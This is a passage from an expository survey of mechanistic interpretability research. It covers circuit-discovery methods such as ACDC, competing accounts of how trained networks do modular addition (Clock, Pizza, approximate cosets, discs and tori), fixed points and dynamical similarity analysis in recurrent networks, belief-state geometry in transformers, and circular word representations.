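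Large language models have too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers use search methods. In a transformer, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. An edge is a connection that carries one part's output to another. ACDC, a common search method, ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes it if the circuit's output probabilities stay close enough to the full model's. A circuit is faithful if ablating everything outside it leaves the model's outputs nearly unchanged.

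Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. Their models had to copy a word from earlier in a list, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the answer is "D". They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture of all four. Three repetitions gave 75 circuits. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

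| Model | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy recovered by edges common to all five conditions | Benefit of band-specific edges that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

The last column suggests that the largest model copies rare and common words in a similar way, even though the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band to these common edges. In the largest model, this improved accuracy on the other bands 97 per cent as much as on the band where they had found the edges.

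The common core can fail even when every circuit does the same thing. Suppose either of two connections, A and B, can carry the answer. ACDC may delete A because B still works, and then has to keep B. In another run, a tiny difference may lead it to delete B and keep A. Both circuits work, but the common core contains neither connection. In every model above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the common core and the full circuits. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also overlapped little more than circuits from different bands (0.39 against 0.37 in the largest model).

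Two further tests support the claim of a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues transplanted activity between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94 per cent of the time. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

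In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation of a model. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect object identification) fixed, but varied the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success and other settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. Even among circuits of the same size, 27 per cent of pairs differed on whether the behaviour belonged mainly to the early, middle or late layers, compared with 38 per cent of pairs of random circuits of the same size.

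Mahale also tested whether these circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' findings might suggest. Interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right and wrong. Their agreement was only 0.015, measured with κ, the chance-corrected statistic used earlier to compare the errors of people and networks, so Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable.

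### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from circuits that do not work well. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right 51 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing between two names would be. Two circuits that perform at chance will not make the same mistakes. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for models with more than 70M parameters all kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy.

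The search methods differ too. Mahale used methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients instead of ablating edges one by one. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' larger models, a method of this kind recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC at the same circuit sizes.

Results also depend on the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on resample ablation. Under zero ablation, the performance of their circuits for models with 410M parameters or more fell to near chance. Mahale deliberately included seven kinds of ablation, and the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size.

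The scores also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly tested whether a circuit's average accuracy held up on other inputs, while κ depends on which individual examples circuits get wrong. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits were right about 88 to 96 per cent of the time, so pairs of circuits would agree on roughly 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The reported agreement is 78 to 93 per cent, so κ might be close to zero for these circuits too. This is only a rough estimate from published ranges, but it suggests that circuits can transfer well even with a low κ. When circuits are nearly always right, their few mistakes may come from the unrelated activity that resample ablation puts into the rest of the network.

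The scoring method can also make a circuit look better than it is. Many studies restore every outgoing connection of any part that appears in the circuit, including connections that the search excluded. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, this practice raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

Yavuz tested three small language models on questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to his uncle, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with activity from the first step, where the right answer is "Simba", made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons instead of searching among them. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of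 the 13 where it was 4 or more.

Alternatives were more common when the model's margin for its answer was smaller. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at one model's results. Arithmetic may explain much of it. If intervening on each neuron reduces the margin by 1, any four neurons are enough to change an answer with a margin of 3.5, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. A margin of 6.5 requires seven neurons, and 12 neurons are too few for two separate groups of seven. The neurons' effects were approximately additive, so separate groups may be contributing to one total instead of carrying out different mechanisms.

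Patching with activity from an unrelated question also reduced the margin substantially, so some of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba". The same neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of a question but much weaker effects on other questions. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task requires the same operation whatever the words are, which makes it easier for one circuit to work for every input.

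## How trained networks do modular addition

Modular addition is a small enough task that researchers can examine every possible input and every hidden unit. They have still disagreed about whether trained networks do it in one way or several, partly because they have described the networks at different levels.

To add modulo n, we add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by n. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Several of the studies below use n = 59, where 30 + 37 = 8 because 67 is 59 + 8. This gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs. For each pair (a, b), the network outputs a score for each of the 59 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one is its answer.

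### Numbers on a circle

We can arrange the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, by placing a at the angle

θ_a = 2πfa/n

which is the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a). The frequency f is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers round the circle. With f = 1, they appear in their usual order. With f = 17, each number is 17 places on from the one before it, and neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119 is two full turns of 59 plus 1. To add two numbers, we add their angles, and full turns make no difference.

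Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and only much later got the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking. From its weights and activity, they concluded that it used this algorithm:

1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of θ_a and θ_b.
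2. Combine them using cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b, and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Give each answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency hardly separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. With n = 59 and f = 17, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994. If the network adds the scores for f = 3 and f = 44, the right answer's total is 3 and the wrong answer's is 0.56. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

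Waves of the predicted form accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform worse, while removing everything else cut its test loss, a measure of error on pairs left out of training, by 70 per cent. The activity of 433 of its 512 hidden units closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, including products such as cos θ_a cos θ_b.

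### The dispute over other groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo n form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups. It represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and scores each answer by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

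score of c = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), twice the score in the earlier algorithm. In a network trained on reorderings of five objects, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The number and kinds of matrix a network used varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

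Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and found a different algorithm. Suppose reordering b moves object 5 to place k, and reordering a then moves whatever is in place j to place 1. Together they move object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. In the paper's example, a hidden unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on j. It also receives the negative of the matching number for k, so the total is zero only when j = k. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero too, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Twenty-five facts like this, one for each object and place, identify the whole reordering. The reorderings that share one of these facts form a coset, and almost every hidden unit took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some kind.

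Comparing scores cannot settle this dispute, because both accounts can predict the same ones. Suppose a network gives c one point for every object that ab and c move to the same place, as the coset account suggests. One of Chughtai and colleagues' two kinds of matrix has a trace equal to this score minus 1. Finding out whether the network multiplies matrices or checks cosets therefore requires examining its hidden units.

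### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even modular addition has more than one solution. They compared two kinds of transformer. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions. In the standard kind of transformer, the weights depend on the inputs, so a head can multiply something it computed from a by something it computed from b, as the trigonometric identities require. In the other kind, the weights are fixed and equal (uniform attention), so the heads can only add.

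Zhong and colleagues named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. The alternative, which they named the Pizza, starts with the same circle but adds the two points as vectors:

cos θ_a + cos θ_b = 2cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2)

sin θ_a + sin θ_b = 2cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)

The sum of the two vectors points at half the angle of a + b, or in the opposite direction. With f = 1, for example, the summed vectors for 3 + 5 and 30 + 37 point in opposite directions, although both answers are 8. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It can compute each absolute value with two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

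The length of the sum causes a more serious difficulty. It is 2|cos(πf(a − b)/n)|, so it depends on how far apart a and b are. For f = 1 it is 1.99 for the pair (3, 5) but only 0.05 for (0, 29), whose points lie almost opposite each other and nearly cancel. The same factor carries over into the score:

Pizza score = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The Clock score has only the second factor. For (0, 29), a Pizza with f = 1 gives almost no information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. With f = 17, the same pair gives a vector of length 0.87.

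A network with uniform attention behaved as the Pizza formula predicts. It used three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle, failing completely at certain values of a − b, and 91.4 per cent right with all three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

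Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. Distance irrelevance is low when a − b largely determines the score of the right answer, and it was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Gradient symmetricity is close to 1 when small changes to the representations of a and b affect the scores in the same way, as they should if the network adds the two. It was 0.99 for the Pizza and 0.33 for the Clock. As the researchers moved gradually from uniform to ordinary attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which was closer to ordinary attention in wider networks.

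This comparison covered only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained. They also defined the Pizza by the pattern in its scores, not by the exact hidden computation. They listed the hidden layer's outputs for every input and confirmed that the layer doubled the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained this step as numerical integration, in which many hidden units with differently shifted waves approximate an integral.

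### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers both algorithms. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Since 7 × 13 = 91, one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then combining the results.

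Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. At frequency 17, the neighbours of 8 are 1 and 15. At frequency 3, they are 28 and 47. If one hidden unit responds to 1, 8 and 15 and another responds to 28, 8 and 47, the only number they both respond to is 8. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets.

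The account relies on what they call simple neurons. Before the ReLU, such a unit's total input is one wave in a plus one wave in b:

X = cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of n. To have at least a probability ρ that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, it is enough to have m frequencies, where

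m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of 0.9 and a margin of 10 per cent, five frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eleven are enough when n = 59,000.

In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically, whether the networks used either kind of attention or none. Replacing first-layer units with the fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100 per cent across many training settings. When n was 66, a composite number, networks tended to use the frequencies that give exact cosets.

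The one clear exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which used all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding either a learned representation or another layer reduced this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The sums of waves that McCracken and colleagues found are compatible with the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in most hidden units. McCracken and colleagues fitted each unit's total input before the ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues fitted its activity after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates product terms, much as squaring cos θ_a + cos θ_b produces 2cos θ_a cos θ_b.

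At this stage McCracken and colleagues still described Clock and Pizza as very different circuits that carry out the same abstract algorithm, just as programmers can implement one search procedure with different data structures. The description is so general that a network would fit it if its units followed waves at several frequencies and its output weights made those waves line up at the right answer. It also connects modular addition to Stander and colleagues' work on cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they have not tested groups between the two extremes of modular addition and the groups Stander and colleagues studied.

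### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza networks also have the same representations. They recorded each unit's total input for all 3,481 pairs, grouped the units by the main frequency of that input, and studied each group together instead of interpreting units one at a time.

They proved that the phases determine the shape of the group's activity. If each unit has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

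X = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Since φ is fixed for each unit, the inputs affect the group only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of the Pizza's vector, and across all possible input pairs they fill a disc.

If the two phases vary independently, the group's activity depends on four numbers: cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. The first two give a position on a circle for a, and the last two give one for b. All pairs of these positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two positions as vectors flattens the torus into the disc.

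The theorem assumes that the units are simple neurons, that the phases for a and b have the same distribution, and that those phases vary continuously from unit to unit. Under these conditions the Clock's circle cannot appear in the first hidden layer's total inputs, because it requires products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The assumption of simple neurons already excludes such products, so the evidence against the Clock has to come from measuring real units.

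Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues and analysed a group of units from each. In both groups, the first two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and showed a disc. The Clock network's units were also most active when a was close to b, a dependence on a − b that had seemed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

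If φ_L and φ_R differ by 2ε, a share sin²ε of the unit's variance falls outside the disc's two dimensions. A figure of 99 per cent therefore implies a typical difference of less than about 11 degrees, or two steps round a circle of 59. The remaining variance could still matter, as low-variance features did in other networks. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer units with simple waves, and their results suggest that this variance is usually unnecessary for getting the right answer, though it could still affect the scores.

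### Tests over many networks

To check that these two networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types. Two types were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the representations of a and b before the hidden layer, and the other placed them side by side. Adding them forces every hidden unit to apply the same weights to a and b, so the phases must match, while placing them side by side allows the phases to differ.

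For each unit they found the pair (a, b) that produced the most activity, which lies on the line a = b if the phases match. They compared the results with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also applied it to Zhong and colleagues' two measures:

| Property | Uniform and ordinary attention | Added and side-by-side inputs |
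|---|---|---|
| Where units are most active | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The two kinds of transformer have very similar phases, but their gradient symmetricity clearly differs on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasise that neither of the older measures always identifies which kind of attention a network has. That is a good reason not to treat the two kinds as entirely separate, although the average difference remains.

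The appendix suggests that some of the difference comes from attention. With ordinary attention, some first-layer units combine a simple wave with a term that depends on a + b, as in the Clock. Attention produces products, but too weakly to replace the simple waves. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by the same group, describes both kinds of transformer as containing both patterns, with Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the scores.

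Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, to analyse deeper networks. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). A program estimates these numbers from a set of points by linking points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increasing that distance, and recording which holes persist.

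Unlike cosine similarities, Betti numbers stay the same when a representation is stretched. But the estimates of them still rely on distances, so the program can miss a small hole. It classified some final scores as discs, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a small hole in the middle of every one they checked by hand. A disc also has the same Betti numbers as a single point or a solid ball, so Betti numbers alone cannot identify a disc.

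The analysis covered networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 random seeds for each. Both kinds of transformer, and the network that adds its inputs, mostly had a disc in the first layer and moved towards a circle in later ones. The side-by-side network had a torus in the first layer and changed directly to a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as universality too, since the disc is a flattened torus and every network ends up with roughly the same circle of answers. Whether the mechanisms count as the same depends heavily on how they are described. The torus keeps a and b separate, while the disc keeps only their vector sum, much as the original adding network kept x1 and x2 separate and the third network kept only their sum. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but the best linear map in the other direction recovers only half the torus's variance.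 This loss of information also makes nearly opposite pairs such as (0, 29) difficult. If "same mechanism" requires the same intermediate information, the side-by-side network has a different mechanism from the others.

The reanalysis gives good evidence that both kinds of transformer begin mainly with vector addition, so the original contrast between a Clock and a Pizza was too sharp. The type of attention still affects how closely the phases match and how early the product terms appear. The shared description also depends on wave-like units, and Zhong and colleagues set aside many networks whose inputs did not form circles.

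### How the votes combine

Independent work supports the vector-addition account for simpler networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23. These networks added the two inputs before the hidden layer. After training, each hidden unit had a single frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice that of its input weights, which is how the network doubles the angle.

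Each unit's contribution contains the right signal plus unwanted waves that depend on its phase. When the phases are evenly spread, the unwanted waves cancel, so the network reaches its answer by something like a majority vote. He and colleagues worked out the total for an idealised network that squares its hidden units' inputs instead of using ReLUs and has the same number of units at every frequency. Apart from a common factor, the score of answer c is

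−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where p is the modulus and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The two false peaks are a trace of the Pizza's dependence on a − b, which remains even with every frequency present.

He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², but did no better than guessing with x or x³. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|. When the phases are evenly spread, the x part cancels, leaving the absolute value that the Pizza algorithm requires.

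*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of single frequencies and aligned phases for a wider family of additions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds periodic features in a network that generates images of the answers. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes units in a Llama language model that specialise in remainders after division by 2 or 5.

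### Multiplication in different coordinates

The unified account has not replaced the older names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as alternative algorithms, and also mentions the approximate Chinese remainder account. The paper studies modular multiplication, where the choice of coordinates can hide a mechanism. An earlier study had found that networks trained to multiply, unlike those trained to add, used all frequencies with no clear pattern.

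When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number g, modulo p, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size before looking for waves. In this order, the network's activity is concentrated in a few frequencies, as it is for addition.

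## Explaining structure from dynamics, data and training

Modular addition is one of the few tasks small enough for researchers to examine every hidden unit on every input. Researchers can also explain a network's structure without listing its parts, using how its activity changes over time, the regularities in its training data, or how training changes its weights. A single explanation of this kind can cover many networks because it doesn't depend on the order or scale of their hidden units.

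### Fixed points

A recurrent network computes each new state from its previous state and the current input:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

A fixed point is a state h* that reproduces itself while the input stays the same. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly:

h_t − h* ≈ J(h_{t−1} − h*)

The matrix J contains the slopes of F at h*. Each eigenvalue determines whether a small disturbance in its direction dies away (size below 1), grows (above 1) or persists (exactly 1). A disturbance that persists allows a network to store a continuous quantity.

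For example, consider a network with one unit:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + 3x_t)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without input, this network has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so nearby states move away from it. The slope at the other two is 0.17, so nearby states return to them. The unit can therefore store one bit. A pulse of x = 1 moves the state from −0.96 to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96 without further input.

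Multiplying the activity by ten would move the outer fixed points to 9.6 and −9.6 but leave the slopes unchanged. In general, an invertible change of coordinates Q turns J into QJQ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The kind of stretch that made cosine similarity misleading in the adding networks therefore doesn't affect the eigenvalues.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, weight penalty and random seed. In the flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each. All the networks did this task well, but their activity, compared using SVCCA, clustered by architecture and activation function.

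The fixed points were much more alike. A typical network had eight stable ones, roughly at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of remembered pulses. It also had unstable ones, where disturbances grew in one, two or three directions. To compare networks without using the fixed points' positions, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting graphs, which gave the probabilities of moving between fixed points, were very similar across architectures.

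Three copies of the one-bit memory would have the same kinds of fixed points. There would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, of which 8 are stable, 12 have one unstable direction, 6 have two and 1 has three. The task nearly forces the eight stable states, since a network must hold any of eight outputs until the next pulse. Some of the agreement was therefore predictable without training any networks. The comparison also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were under 10 per cent of the total but the most likely to differ.

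On a task that required adding up a noisy signal, the networks kept the running total on an approximate line attractor, a row of fixed points where the state can rest at any point. The simplest architecture did this with one eigenvalue near 1, while the others used many. The arrangement of the fixed points still varied with the activation function. Later studies of other tasks found recurrent networks with qualitatively different solutions, so the shared arrangement is best treated as a finding about these tasks.

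### Dynamical motifs

A network that performs several tasks can reuse the same fixed points. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 tasks. In one task the network receives a direction, stores it and later responds in that direction, while in another it responds in the opposite direction. The inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial, so each phase has its own fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated test cases, includes these tasks partly for that reason.

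While the network remembers a direction, its state rests on a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points with a place for every direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the input changes and a ring appears in a different position. To find out whether it was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs:

u = (1 − α)u_memory + αu_response

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found a ring at every step. Over this range, the ring rotated from directions orthogonal to the output weights into directions that overlap with them.

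Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable pattern of this kind a dynamical motif. The two memory tasks shared the ring, and two categorisation tasks shared a pair of stable points. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped as the inputs changed, which suggests that the tasks used separate motifs. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that blending the inputs differently might still have connected them.

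Ablation supported this account. Silencing one cluster of units impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. It badly distorted the fixed points of the response phase but not those of the stimulus phase. In networks whose units could have negative activity, the motifs did not line up with clusters of units, so a search for specialised units would have missed them. The same groups of tasks appeared across 48 combinations of settings, and more strongly than in untrained networks. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

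### Comparing dynamics from recordings

Searching for fixed points requires a network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. In 2023 Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings:

1. Record each system's activity over time, and join each state to several earlier ones.
2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next joined state from the current one. With enough earlier states, this linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
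3. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two systems' matrices closest together:

d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

Ostrow and colleagues compared 240 flip-flop networks. Procrustes distance grouped them by architecture, while nearly all the distances from dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) were close to zero. They also simulated three decision-making systems with different fixed points, with inputs chosen so that the systems' average activity looked the same. DSA separated these almost perfectly. Bending a ring attractor barely changed its DSA score, but joining the ends of a line attractor to form a ring changed it sharply.

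*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a version of dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) that needs less computation, for large comparisons. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) applied DSA to networks that had reached a range of solutions, only some of which encoded information in the phase of an oscillation. DSA doesn't account for inputs, so similar systems can look different if they receive different ones. *InputDSA* is designed to separate a system's own dynamics from the effects of its input.

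Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, question whether the distance measures the right thing at all. Two systems f and g have the same dynamics if some one-to-one relabelling h of their states satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

For two systems to have the same dynamics, taking a step and then relabelling the states must give the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Causal abstraction imposes a similar condition on a network and an algorithm. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) allows any rotation of the matrices fitted to the two systems, but some rotations correspond to no relabelling of the states, and some relabellings do not produce a rotation. Neither a small nor a large DSA distance therefore proves whether two systems have the same dynamics.

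Godara and colleagues propose searching only among matrices that come from a relabelling. Their method recognised matching systems that DSA missed, but these were simple one-variable systems, and the researchers had supplied a family of relabellings that included the right one. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, instead learn a smooth relabelling between two models. In both approaches, researchers have to decide which relabellings to allow, just as they have to decide which alignment maps to allow in causal abstraction.

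### What a good predictor has to track

Researchers can also start with the process that generated the data and work out what any good predictor would have to track. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) did this for hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R for ever, where R is a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position starts by giving each position a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are the observer's belief, η. After a symbol x, the new belief is

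η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

T(x) contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The beliefs below list the probabilities that the next position is 0, 1 and R:

| Symbols seen | Belief | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
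| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, but a recurrent network that represented them identically would lose information it needed one step later. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can attend to earlier symbols, so Shai and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis to test.

They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states, where each belief is a point in a triangle and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression was not just forcing the activity into the expected shape.

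Another process emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about this process's state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer.

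This is a stricter test than most probing, because the theory specified the whole shape in advance. But the test does not show whether the network uses the beliefs or how it updates them. The theory also does not explain why the beliefs were linearly decodable, since a hand-built transformer solves the 36-belief task without representing the beliefs linearly. The processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold them only in compressed form.

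*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives belief geometry for generalised hidden Markov models, in which the tracked quantities need not be probabilities. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) identifies a limit of the approach. An ideal predictor in that study tracks ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a hidden cause, but knowing this is not enough to predict how a trained network will handle sequences left out of its training. To explain that, the paper looks to the architecture and suggests that transformers may represent similar states similarly.

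### Circles from word statistics

Language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace both shapes to how often words appear near one another. They start from a table with entries

M_ij ≈ ln(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. Simple word-embedding models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, learn the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

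Suppose the entries for the four seasons are as follows, using invented numbers:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. After centring, the leading eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 5. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced round a circle. Any other entries that depend only on this distance would give the same circle, as long as neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones.

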